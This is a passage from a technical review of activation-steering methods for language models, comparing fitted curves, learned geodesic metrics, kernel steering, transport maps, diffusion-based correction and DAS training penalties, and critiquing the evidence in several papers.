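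The number of such points varies a lot between tasks. A path from Tuesday to Friday has about 16 of its 50 points in each gap between neighbouring days. Two randomly chosen ages from 10 to 100 are about 31 years apart on average, so a typical path between ages has fewer than two points per year. Nearly every point on it is therefore close to a centroid, and the lower energy for ages is weak evidence about the curve between centroids.

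Between neighbouring days, such as Friday and Saturday, the behaviour manifold is itself interpolated by a spline, and the task's prompts may never have produced the outputs on it. A low energy there means that the interpolated activation curve produces outputs close to this interpolated output curve. That could easily happen without either curve being natural, because almost any short path from Friday to Saturday will at some point give an output split mainly between the two days, and the behaviour manifold there consists of roughly such mixtures.

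The obvious missing comparison is with a path of straight segments from Tuesday's centroid to Wednesday's, then Thursday's, then Friday's. Wurgaft and colleagues compare the curve only with a single straight line between the endpoints, as do Sarfati and colleagues in the corresponding test. On a flat circle, the segments would never be more than 0.10 radii from the arc, compared with 0.78 for the single line. The segments would be farther from the curve if the real loop has strong ripples. For age instead of weekday, the segments and the curve should be almost indistinguishable.

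If straight segments between consecutive centroids produced equally natural outputs, the benefit would come from passing through the centroids in order, and the curvature between them would hardly matter. The method would still be useful for steering, but it would be much weaker evidence that the model uses a continuous curve.

A sharper test would be to fit the curve without Wednesday's centroid, steer to where the curve predicts it should be, and check whether the model answers Wednesday. The midpoint of a straight segment from Tuesday to Thursday is at only 62% of the circle's radius, so the curve and the segment make clearly different predictions. Kantamneni and Tegmark provide this kind of evidence for the helix with held-out numbers, but they did not compare the helix with straight segments. Activations from prompts such as "very late on Friday" could also help check points that don't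 correspond to a single answer.

### Where the method has yet to work

Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they chose simple tasks whose answers directly display the concept. They have not tested more abstract behaviour, such as refusing a request or flattering the user, where it is unclear what the centroids should be or whether a single curve would be suitable. They also measured only the next token, whereas a change in a model's tendency to flatter would have to show up over whole responses and might not correspond to any one word.

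Their coordinates also rely on knowing how the answers relate to one another, which is easy for weekdays but hard for most concepts. They suggest that the method would apply much more widely if it could fit the geometry without this knowledge. Methods that learn distances from data aim to do this.

A final limit is that Wurgaft and colleagues intervened at layer 28, by which point the model's answer is largely determined. They say that they manipulated only the output and left control of intermediate quantities for future work. Feucht and colleagues found that the same model computes months by ordinary addition, so steering round the circle of months can change which month the model outputs without showing how it would have computed that month.

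## Shortest paths under metrics learned from activations or outputs

Fitting a spline requires labelled centroids and an order in which to join them. A more general approach assigns a length to every small movement in activation space, makes movements through unnatural regions longer, and looks for the shortest path between two activations. If this metric is right, the shortest path from Tuesday to Friday should pass through Wednesday and Thursday without anyone specifying the order of the days.

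### Three ways to measure length

The prices come from a metric, which assigns a matrix G(h) to each activation h. The length of a path π(t), with t running from 0 to 1, is

L(π) = ∫₀¹ √(π̇(t)ᵀ G(π(t)) π̇(t)) dt

where π̇(t) is the path's velocity. A geodesic is the path of least length between two endpoints. Wurgaft and colleagues describe steering methods as geodesics under three metrics, which in slightly simplified notation are

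G_I(h) = I

G_E(h) = I / (α·p(h) + β)

G_F(h) = J(h)ᵀJ(h) + εI

Under G_I, the identity matrix, every movement costs its ordinary length, so geodesics are straight lines.

G_E is a density metric, so the same step counts as shorter where activations are dense and longer where they are sparse. Here p(h) is proportional to the density of natural activations, and α and β are positive constants.

G_F is a pullback metric, which measures how much a movement in h changes the output. The Jacobian J(h) contains the rates at which the output coordinates (here, square roots of probabilities) change with h. A path's length is roughly the distance the output travels, and ε adds a small length to movements that don't change the output.

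### When a detour is cheaper

Suppose the weekday loop is a thin circle of radius 1, with density 1 on the circle and 0 elsewhere. The straight line from Tuesday to Friday has an ordinary length of 1.95, and the route around the circle has a length of 2.69.

With α = 3 and β = 1, G_E is 1/4 on the circle and 1 inside it. The metric multiplies ordinary distance by the square root of G_E, which is 0.5 on the circle and 1 inside. The path along the circle therefore has length 2.69 × 0.5 = 1.35, which is shorter than the straight line's 1.95.

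The result depends on the constants. With α = 0.5, each unit of distance along the circle has length 0.82 under the metric, so the path around the circle has length 2.20 and the straight line is shorter. For days one or two apart, the shortest path would still follow the circle, because the detour adds less distance. A density metric allows paths through the empty middle, and a researcher who penalizes that region too lightly will get curved paths for some pairs and straight ones for others.

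Gaps in the data have a similar effect. Gupta and colleagues found seven clusters of weekday activations with little between them. If only half of the circle is dense and the metric weights the gaps as heavily as the middle, then with α = 3 the detour has length 2.02 under the metric, and the straight line is again shorter. Wurgaft and colleagues' spline avoids this problem because it crosses the gaps regardless of their density.

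### What a pullback metric leaves cheap

For weekdays, the output has seven independent numbers, so at any activation at most seven independent directions out of 4,096 can change it to first order. Moving one unit in any of the remaining directions adds √ε to the path length, or about 0.03 for ε = 0.001.

*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) learns a pullback metric from data. Its glossary wrongly states that the encoder makes paths off the activation manifold longer by compressing off-manifold directions. Under JᵀJ, compressing a direction makes steps along it shorter, so the metric by itself would let a path leave the manifold with almost no added length.

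The shortest path between two output distributions also need not pass through the intermediate answers. If the model is certain of each day, the square-root vectors for different days are at right angles. The shortest path from Tuesday to Friday is then a quarter circle, along which Tuesday fades out as Friday fades in. A path that passes through certainty about Wednesday and then Thursday is three times as long. Wurgaft and colleagues avoid the shortcut by defining distance along the behaviour manifold, whereas Oozeer and colleagues use distances between any two output distributions.

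### Computing a geodesic

A computer can't adjust a continuous path directly, so the usual procedure replaces it with a chain of points π₀, π₁, …, π_K. The two endpoints stay fixed, and the points between them move to reduce the total length. Oozeer and colleagues use K = 50 steps and minimise

L = Σₖ √(‖J(πₖ)Δₖ‖² + ε‖Δₖ‖²), with Δₖ = πₖ₊₁ − πₖ

The optimization starts from the straight line and runs for up to 200 iterations of L-BFGS, which uses past gradients to take better steps than plain gradient descent.

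The search can easily end at a local minimum that isn't the shortest path. On the weekday circle, the density is flat throughout the empty middle, so bending the straight line slightly only makes it longer. The straight line is therefore a local minimum even when the path around the circle is much shorter under the learned metric. The longer way around from Tuesday to Friday, through Monday and Sunday, is also a local minimum.

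Discretisation can also create false shortcuts, because the formula evaluates the metric only at the start of each step. In the density example with α = 3, 49 points could stay at Tuesday and the last step could jump to Friday. That step would be measured using the metric's low value at Tuesday, giving a total of 0.98. Minimising the sum of squared lengths discourages such jumps because it favours even steps.

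Oozeer and colleagues also hold J fixed while computing each gradient, which is faster but ignores how the metric changes from place to place. With a density metric, a path that started as a straight line could never bend, because the remaining gradient would point along the line. A pullback metric weights some directions more than others, so the path can bend, but the result may not be a true geodesic.

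In high dimensions, density can vary enormously even among typical points. In a standard Gaussian with 4,096 dimensions, one standard deviation in log density corresponds to a factor of more than 10¹⁹ in density. No choice of α and β can make paths through all ordinary activations similarly short unless the researcher first compresses this range. The density is also highest at the mean, so geodesics bend towards averages that may be unlike any real activation.

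### Learning the metric from outputs

Oozeer and colleagues' main method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an activation into a short code and rebuilds the activation from it. The encoder φ has hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, and the code has one number per possible answer. The main part of the training objective is

(‖φ(hᵢ) − φ(hⱼ)‖ − dᵢⱼ)² · e^(−0.1dᵢⱼ)

where dᵢⱼ is the Hellinger distance between the model's outputs for prompts i and j. Straight-line distance between codes thus comes to match distance between outputs, and the encoder's Jacobian takes the place of J in G_F.

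Training requires a list of answer tokens, such as the seven weekdays, but not labels for the prompts or an order for the answers. The evaluation still uses labelled centroids as endpoints. The experiments used the same four tasks as Wurgaft and colleagues, with 1,000 to 1,100 activations per task from layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. The 1,029 weekday activations came from only 49 distinct questions, each phrased 21 ways.

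The baselines were a straight line and a spline. Lower energy means outputs closer to the behaviour manifold, and "visited" is the share of in-between answers that became the model's top choice at some point on the path.

| Task | Energy, line | Energy, spline | Energy, learned metric | Visited, spline | Visited, learned metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.0085 | 37% | 63% |
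| Months | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 | 82% | 50% |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 | 59% | 28% |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 | 95% | 14% |

The learned metric had by far the lowest energy for weekdays and months. The spline had the lowest for letters, and the straight line had the lowest for ages. The spline passed through more of the in-between answers on every task except weekdays. One would expect this advantage, because only the spline is given the order of the answers.

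Oozeer and colleagues suggest that the baselines score well on the larger tasks because they mostly fail to steer. This explanation is hard to believe for the age task, where the spline passed through 95% of the in-between ages and always ended with the target age as the top answer.

### Path or replacement?

A more serious problem with the comparison, which Oozeer and colleagues partly acknowledge, is that the learned-metric paths replaced the whole 4,096-dimensional activation, while both baselines replaced only 64 principal components and kept the rest of the activation from the original prompt.

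The effect is visible at the endpoints. Every path for a given pair ends at the target centroid, so the choice of metric can't affect the output there. But for weekdays, the target day's average probability was 0.20 at the end of the learned-metric paths and 0.05 at the end of the baselines. This difference must come from how much of the activation each method replaced.

Oozeer and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained 15 encoders on the 64 components for weekdays. The encoders used different distances and loss weights, but all gave almost exactly the same energy as the straight line. They conclude that the gains depend on working in the full activation space with output distances. A simpler reading is that the gains came from changing the replacement, and that changing the geometry made no difference.

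The experiments lack one control, a straight line in the full 4,096 dimensions. Their optimiser starts from this path, so testing it would have taken little extra work. They list it as a follow-up.

They compared the encoder with the metric it approximates by computing J exactly through the last layers of the model for all 21 pairs of weekdays. The paths found with the encoder and with the exact J differed on average by 0.2% of the distance between endpoints and had the same energy, 0.0085. But both searches started from the same straight line, so the agreement could mean either that the encoder is accurate or that neither search moved far from that line. They do not report how far the paths were from it.

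The energy also makes the weekday result look better than it is. The output moved an average Hellinger distance of only 0.31 along the learned-metric paths. Two distributions that far apart overlap by 90%, so steering from one day to another typically changed the output very little. The target day's probability of 0.20 was not much higher than the 0.14 from guessing evenly among seven days, and the target was the top answer at the end of the path for only 16 of the 21 pairs. For letters, the target was the top answer for 48% of pairs.

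The baselines in this table behave differently from those in the original work. Wurgaft and colleagues' weekday score for the spline is about 0.007 per point, compared with 0.101 here if the scores in this table are averages, as the formula indicates. The large advantage of splines over straight lines is also absent. Oozeer and colleagues used many paraphrases and describe the model as the instruction-tuned version, which may explain part of the gap. Until the gap is explained, the table is weak evidence for or against either method.

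### How curved is the space?

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, ask whether activation space is curved enough for any of this to matter. They trained several variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn codes that roughly follow a standard Gaussian, on activations for four concepts: self-awareness, wealth-seeking, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). For 500 random pairs of codes per concept, they computed the distortion ratio

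R = d_geo(z₁, z₂) / ‖z₁ − z₂‖

Here d_geo is the geodesic length under a metric pulled back through the decoders, which turn codes into activations. The paper reports many ratios well above 1, with distributions that differ between concepts, and concludes that a flat geometry does not approximate activation space well.

The ratio does not establish this, because it divides a distance between decoded activations by a distance between codes, and the two are in different units. A decoder that multiplies every code by 3 gives R = 3 everywhere with no curvature. A decoder that stretches one direction by 5 and leaves another unchanged gives ratios from 1 to 5, also without curvature. VAE training makes such stretching likely, since it pulls the codes towards unit variance regardless of the scale of the activations.

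Dividing the geodesic length by the straight-line distance between the decoded activations would remove the difference in units. On the flat weekday circle, that ratio is 1.03 for neighbouring days and 1.38 for Tuesday and Friday.

### Steering in kernel space

Raval and colleagues' steering method does not compute geodesics. It uses kernel principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation after adding products of coordinates to the original ones. A straight line in this larger space can be a curve in activation space. Steering has four steps:

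1. Convert the current activation to about 20 kernel coordinates.
2. Move it along the line between the two class averages in those coordinates.
3. Convert the result back to an activation, which is only possible approximately.
4. Add back whatever part of the original activation the conversion loses.

They compared this with adding the difference between class averages. For the first four rows below, the score is the percentage-point increase in the probability of choosing the answer that shows the behaviour. For the other rows, it is the increase in a language model's rating (out of 100) of the trait.

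| Concept | Llama 3.2 1B, Curveball | Llama 3.2 1B, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
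| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |

Curveball steering outperformed linear steering in seven of the eight comparisons on multiple-choice behaviour, sometimes by a wide margin. On open-ended traits, it did better in three comparisons, tied in one and did worse in four. For rudeness in Llama, its effect was less than a third of linear steering's. The abstract's claim that it "consistently outperforms" linear steering is therefore too strong.

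Steering strength also has different units in the two methods, because one moves in kernel coordinates and the other in activation space. Linear steering hardly affected Phi's multiple-choice answers but strongly affected its open-ended ones, so it would be worth checking whether the range of strengths was wide enough for the multiple-choice questions.

Raval and colleagues tested whether steered points stay near the manifold only on synthetic data, with two classes placed on patches of a sphere in 512 dimensions. At high curvature, Curveball's deviation from the manifold was about a third of linear steering's. Part of this advantage comes from the design of the test. To convert back from kernel coordinates, they took a weighted average of training points, which can't leave the convex hull of those points however strong the steering. They also raised the curvature by shrinking the sphere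 up to 200-fold while keeping the same steering strengths, so linear steps overshot by more as the sphere shrank.

### Natural outputs from unnatural activations

The main objection to all output-based scores is that an optimised path may produce natural-looking outputs from activations far from any that ordinary prompts produce. The GPT-2 patches that acted through dormant directions show that normal outputs can result from unusual internal mechanisms.

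Adding a large detour to a steering path in a direction that does not affect the output leaves the path's output energy unchanged, although the activations may end up far from any natural one. The ε term in G_F discourages such detours by penalizing length, but it does not keep the path near natural activations. If natural activations curve along a direction that does not affect the output, the shortest path under G_F still goes straight instead of following the curve.

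Of these three papers, only the one by Wurgaft and colleagues measures both activations and outputs in a language model, because its reverse experiment also compares activations optimised for natural outputs with the fitted activation curve. The two kinds of path are related but far from identical, with R² values of 0.47 to 0.78.

Oozeer and colleagues measure only outputs. They plot activation paths that run through the cloud of natural activations, but these paths come from a different variant, trained on distances between activations. The versions of that variant that they scored steered no better than the straight line. Raval and colleagues also scored steered activations in the last layer, using classifiers trained on their activation datasets to predict behavioural labels. But these scores measure only whether the target concept is present, so an activation far outside the natural region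 could also score well.

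## Moving an edited activation back towards the natural region

Fitted curves and geodesics require a researcher to plan the path before making an edit. It is often easier to make a simple edit, even one that leaves the natural region, and then correct the result. Another option is to train the edit so that its results stay close to natural activations.

### Restoring the norm and limiting the projection

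The simplest corrections need no model of the natural region. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, used two of them while steering Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They built a unit vector v from the ten SAE latents whose activity differed most between two sets of prompts, such as toxic and non-toxic ones. After adding αv to an activation h, they restored its original norm and then limited its projection on v:

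h₁ = h + αv

h₂ = h₁ · ‖h‖/‖h₁‖

h₃ = h₂ + (c − h₂·v)v

Here c is the projection h₂·v, clipped to a chosen range.

These two steps do different things. In the earlier example, the steering vector v is three times as long as the activation h and at right angles to it. If h has length 10, rescaling the edited activation to that length leaves a component of 9.5 along v and only 3.2 along h. Rescaling doesn't change the edited activation's direction, so its main effect is to make later blocks' additions larger relative to the activation.

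Clipping changes the vector's direction. If the upper limit is 5, the projection drops from 9.5 to 5, and the original activation's share of the vector's length rises from 32% to 53%. Clipping also shortens the vector from 10 to 5.9, which undoes part of the first step.

On part of the toxicity task in Gemma, these corrections reduced perplexity (here, a measure of how unlikely the text is under GPT-2) from about 82 to 30 and cut repetition to about a third. But Eshraghi and colleagues also switched on a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to choose tokens it has already used, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing the activations.

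They argue that weaker steering doesn't explain the improvement, because they applied the same steering with and without the corrections. However, the corrections act after the steering and can weaken it. Reducing toxicity presumably means subtracting v, and the corrections' lower limit of 0 would stop the subtraction once the component along v reached 0. They give no toxicity scores for this comparison, so we can't tell whether the steering worked equally well in both conditions.

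One proposal is to steer only some of the tokens, chosen at random. In Llama, steering half of them kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. Making Gemma's text more fearful was harder. Steering half the tokens raised the probability of fear by 0.11 on average, and steering 90% raised it by 0.25. Steering fewer tokens creates fewer unusual activations, but it moves each steered activation just as far.

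Neither correction accounts for the shape of the natural region. For example, the Tuesday–Friday midpoint still has only 23% of its weekday signal after its norm is restored.

### Matching distributions with a transport map

A transport map moves a whole set of source activations so that their distribution matches that of a target set. Activation Transport, which Rodriguez and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an affine version, meaning that it only stretches, rotates and shifts the activations. In the simplest affine map, each coordinate hᵢ becomes

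μ_target + (σ_target/σ_source)(hᵢ − μ_source)

where μ and σ are that coordinate's mean and standard deviation in the two sets. If the standard deviations are equal, this is the same as adding the difference between the means.

In the four-input network from Grant and colleagues, adding that difference moved B1 and B2 outside class A's natural activations. Scaling each coordinate separately wouldn't fix this, because the first two coordinates don't vary in class B and no scaling can give them the variation they have in class A. At best, such a map sends both B1 and B2 to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network does not put in class A.

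An affine map that can mix coordinates solves the problem exactly:

(h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) → (1 − h₄, h₄, 1, 0)

This sends B1 to A1 and B2 to A2. Swapping the two targets would match the distributions equally well, with the same total squared distance. Matching two populations therefore doesn't determine which natural activation a particular edit should produce.

Affine maps also can't bend shapes, so they turn a line into a line and an ellipse into an ellipse. If the source activations form a Gaussian cloud and the targets form a unit circle, the best affine map gives the cloud the circle's mean and covariance but leaves most points well inside or outside the circle. A map that fits the circle has to push each point directly outwards or inwards onto it. Two points on either side of the centre then end up on opposite sides of the circle, however close together they started.

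The evidence on how well transport maps steer is mixed at best. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng et al., 2026) compared several methods on AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model rates responses for the target concept, instruction following and fluency, giving a combined score from 0 to 2. With edits at layer 20, Activation Transport scored 0.144 on Gemma 2 2B and 0.270 on Gemma 2 9B, slightly below the 0.178 and 0.322 for adding the difference between class averages. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.731 and 1.075. These scores measure steering, not whether the activations are natural, so a map could match the target distribution well and still score poorly.

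### A diffusion model of activations

A generative model can learn a curved region without anyone specifying its shape. The diffusion models that Luo and colleagues trained, which can also estimate an activation's density, do this for the middle layer of Llama models. Training mixes each activation z₀ with random Gaussian noise ε:

z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

At t = 0 this is the activation, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. A network û receives the mixture and t, and training minimises

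‖û(z_t, t) − (ε − z₀)‖²

The training target in flow matching is ε − z₀, the velocity that leads from the activation z₀ to the noise ε. Many pairs of activation and noise can produce the same mixture, so the best prediction is the average velocity over those pairs. Following the predicted velocity backwards from noise in small steps produces a new activation.

To correct an edited activation, Luo and colleagues start partway along this process:

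1. Add the steering vector to the activation.
2. Standardise the result by subtracting each coordinate's natural mean and dividing by its natural standard deviation.
3. Mix the result with noise in equal parts (t = 0.5).
4. Follow the predicted velocity back to t = 0 in 20 steps.
5. Undo the standardisation and return the activation to the language model.

The noise is meant to hide what is unnatural about the edit, and the learned model replaces the lost detail with something plausible. More noise gives a stronger correction but preserves less of the original. The technique comes from image editing.

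How well this works depends on how closely the diffusion model has learned the natural distribution. For Llama 8B, samples generated from pure noise were only slightly closer to real activations, by the Fréchet distances given earlier, than SAE reconstructions, which had the advantage of starting from real activations. The gap was much wider for Llama 1B, where the distance was 0.53 for the samples and 1.99 for the SAE reconstructions. The distance between two sets of real activations was 0.22. These distances were measured on generated samples, so they don't show how natural an edited activation is after correction.

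Luo and colleagues also noised and denoised unedited activations, then put them back into the language model at every token except special ones. This raised the model's loss on ordinary text by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for SAE reconstructions. They suggest the SAE's reconstructions are farther off the manifold. That may partly explain the difference, but an SAE also discards information because it describes each activation with only a few latents. The test doesn't separate the two effects.

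### How much of the edit survives

The correction can weaken the edit, and in an idealised case we can calculate by how much. Suppose natural activations are Gaussian and the diffusion model has learned them perfectly. Along a direction in which standardised activations have standard deviation s, the average share of an edit that survives is

(1 − t)s / √((1 − t)²s² + t²)

where t is the amount of noise at the start.

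| Natural standard deviation s | Share of edit kept, t = 0.5 | Share of edit kept, t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (dormant direction) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 2% |
| 1 | 71% | 24% |
| 3 | 95% | 60% |

The correction completely removes movement along a dormant direction, which is what a researcher would want for a patch along a direction like the one Makelov and colleagues studied in GPT-2.

But the correction doesn't always bring an activation back to the natural region. With s = 1 and t = 0.5, an edit of ten standard deviations shrinks to about seven, which is still far outside. A trained network might do better or worse, since the noised version of such an edit is also unlike anything in its training data. This limit matters because Luo and colleagues found the correction most useful when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical activation.

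An activation can also return to the natural region in the wrong place. Suppose natural activations lie all around the weekday loop and, after standardising, have a standard deviation of 1 along each of the loop's two directions. A perfect diffusion model would move the Tuesday–Friday midpoint onto the loop, but the added noise would largely determine where. The midpoint would land nearest to Wednesday or Thursday only 39% of the time, compared with 29% for a random point on the loop. Even an unedited Wednesday activation would stay closest to Wednesday only 47% of the time.

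Correcting unedited activations raises the loss only slightly, which suggests that the correction preserves most of the information the language model needs. However, this loss is averaged over web text, so it could hide large changes in a detail that rarely matters there, such as the day of the week. A researcher can test for this by correcting unedited activations from the task being studied and counting how often the model's answer changes.

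### Better text from corrected edits

Luo and colleagues evaluated corrected edits by the text that resulted. They steered Llama 8B along 500 SAE directions, towards three personas (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating), and towards positive sentiment. A language model or classifier rated how strongly the text showed the target concept, and they measured fluency separately. Corrected edits usually achieved higher concept scores than uncorrected ones at the same level of fluency. Using larger diffusion models trained on more data also improved sentiment steering.

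Turning down the steering strength improves fluency but lowers the concept score. The corrected edits achieved a better trade-off between the two than adjusting the strength did, so the correction must do more than weaken the edits.

Some of the extra strength seems to offset what the correction removes. In Luo and colleagues' evil persona examples, a steering coefficient of 3.0 with the correction gave the same fluency as 2.0 without it. If 71% of the edit survived, as in the idealised case with s = 1, a coefficient of 3.0 would be equivalent to about 2.1. Both versions scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency, so strong steering still harmed the text even with the correction.

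The correction also can't repair a mismatch between an activation and the rest of its prompt, because the diffusion model treats each token separately. Luo and colleagues suggest modelling several tokens together. They also propose giving the diffusion model the clean activation as an extra input, which could reduce the loss of information.

### Flows that make the edit themselves

Later methods use a learned flow to produce the edit as well as correct it. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a flow model that also takes a text description, such as "Be helpful", as input. It edits an activation by running the flow partway towards noise under one description and then back under another. It adds no random noise, so the activation would return unchanged if the two descriptions were the same and the calculation were exact. This avoids one source of information loss in Luo and colleagues'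 method. The flow still models one activation at a time, but it takes the layer and token position into account.

Jin and colleagues train a flow directly on how well the steered language model predicts text that shows the target concept. On Gemma 2 2B, the flow scored 1.015 for concepts absent from training, compared with 0.762 for prompting. When they divided the flow into ten steps, the early and late steps pointed in quite different directions, so the paths were clearly curved.

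A curved path doesn't necessarily follow the natural region, though. The training objective rewards the right output text and keeps the flows for different concepts apart, but has no term for staying close to natural activations. The curvature shows that bending the path helped with the task, but the path could bend towards any activations that produce suitable text, including unnatural ones.

### Training a patch to stay close

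All the methods so far concern steering. For DAS, Grant and colleagues add a training penalty for divergent activations, which they call the counterfactual latent (CL) loss, after an earlier paper by Grant.

The penalty needs a target for each patch. Suppose a patch should produce an activation in which one variable has the value u and another has the value w. The researcher finds natural activations from inputs where the variables have those values, and averages them to get the target h_CL. For a patched activation ĥ, the loss is

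L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ · (ĥ·h_CL)/(‖ĥ‖‖h_CL‖)

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. If both vectors have length n and cosine similarity ρ, the first term is n²(1 − ρ), while the second changes by only ½(1 − ρ) as the vectors move apart. At length 10, distance therefore counts 200 times as much as direction. Training minimises

L_DAS + εL_CL

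where L_DAS rewards the correct output and ε sets the weight of the penalty.

Grant and colleagues first tried this on an existing Boundless DAS experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model. Small values of ε reduced the EMD between patched and natural activations while keeping accuracy about the same. Accuracy is the share of patches that produce the output the hypothesised variable predicts.

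They then tested a version that applies the penalty only to the directions DAS associates with a variable. They trained a small network to classify synthetic data with ten classes arranged in a two-by-five grid, some noise around each grid point, and 16 further dimensions of pure noise. Training DAS only on the new penalty gave an EMD of 0.007 along the two meaningful dimensions and an accuracy of 99.9%, compared with 0.032 and 99.7% when DAS was trained on outputs.

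The second result is more informative than the drop in EMD alone. When DAS trains on outputs, it can use any pathway that produces the right answer, including a hidden one. The penalty never uses the network's outputs, so training did not favor hidden pathways that produce the right answers, yet the patches still produced those answers. A patch could still use a hidden pathway by chance, but the usual reason to expect this was absent.

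Alignments trained on the penalty alone also transferred better to classes they had not seen. These alignments are among the 30 used to compute the correlation between EMD and transfer described earlier.

The method assumes that the average is a sensible target. This assumption is reasonable on the synthetic grid, where points cluster around the average for their class. It fails in the four-input network, where the average of A1 and A2 isn't in class A. It would also fail if some other feature made a variable's activations form a loop, since their average would be in the empty middle. The researcher also needs to know the value of every variable in the natural activations and find enough inputs with the right combination of values.

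### Small divergence and hidden pathways

Grant and colleagues warn that reducing the size of the divergence doesn't guarantee the removal of hidden pathways. Their own four-input network can illustrate why. For the natural activation A1, which is (1, 0, 1, 0), the hidden unit receives

1 + 0 − 1 − 0 = 0

so it is exactly at its threshold. Changing the last coordinate to −0.01 is enough to activate it, although the activation has moved by only 0.01.

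In the original network, this movement adds 0.01 to a score of about 0.25. If the network multiplied the hidden unit's output by 100 before adding it to the score, the same movement would add 1, four times A1's natural score. Testing the network on natural inputs would not reveal this, because the hidden unit is zero on all of them.

### Fluency and faithfulness

Better fluency can make an edited network seem to work more like the unedited one. The repetition penalty that Eshraghi and colleagues used, for example, changes which tokens the model chooses, so it can make text more fluent without moving the edited activation any closer to natural ones. Correct output can mislead in the same way. The shifted B1's label was exactly right, even though it came from a unit that no natural input activates.

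Poor fluency is somewhat more informative, because it shows that an edit disrupted something. But it doesn't show that the edit's effect on the target concept was artificial. An edit could change the concept through the model's usual mechanism and damage the output's grammar through a different one.

Correcting an activation can also change what the experiment tests. In the earlier example, two coordinates had a correlation of 0.9, and patching the first coordinate of (2, 2) into (−2, −2) gave (2, −2). In the idealised Gaussian case, adding noise at t = 0.5 and removing it moves this to (0.6, −0.6) on average. This undoes 35% of the patch's change to the first coordinate, from −2 to 2, and moves the second coordinate, which the researcher meant to leave alone, by 1.4. The corrected activation is more natural, but the experiment no longer isolates the effect of the first coordinate.

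For someone who only wants to control a model, this may not matter. If the aim is less toxic text, it is enough that the output becomes less toxic and stays fluent, with few unwanted changes across many prompts. A correction is useful if it improves that trade-off, whichever coordinates it moves. Prompting is an important comparison because all the activations it produces come from a real input, and on AxBench it outperformed most of the steering methods that Jin and colleagues listed.

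Explanation has stricter requirements, because the researcher needs to know how much of the intended edit survived, what else the correction changed, and whether the later layers then behaved as they do on a natural input with the same properties. Correcting an unedited activation is a useful control, because any effect must come from the correction.

If an effect disappears after correction, the original edit may have relied on a hidden pathway, or the correction may have made the edit too weak. To tell which, the researcher can strengthen the edit until the corrected activation reaches the intended value along the patched direction. If the effect returns, weakening was a likely cause. If it doesn't, the original result probably depended on something the correction removed, and the researcher should check whether natural inputs ever produce that.
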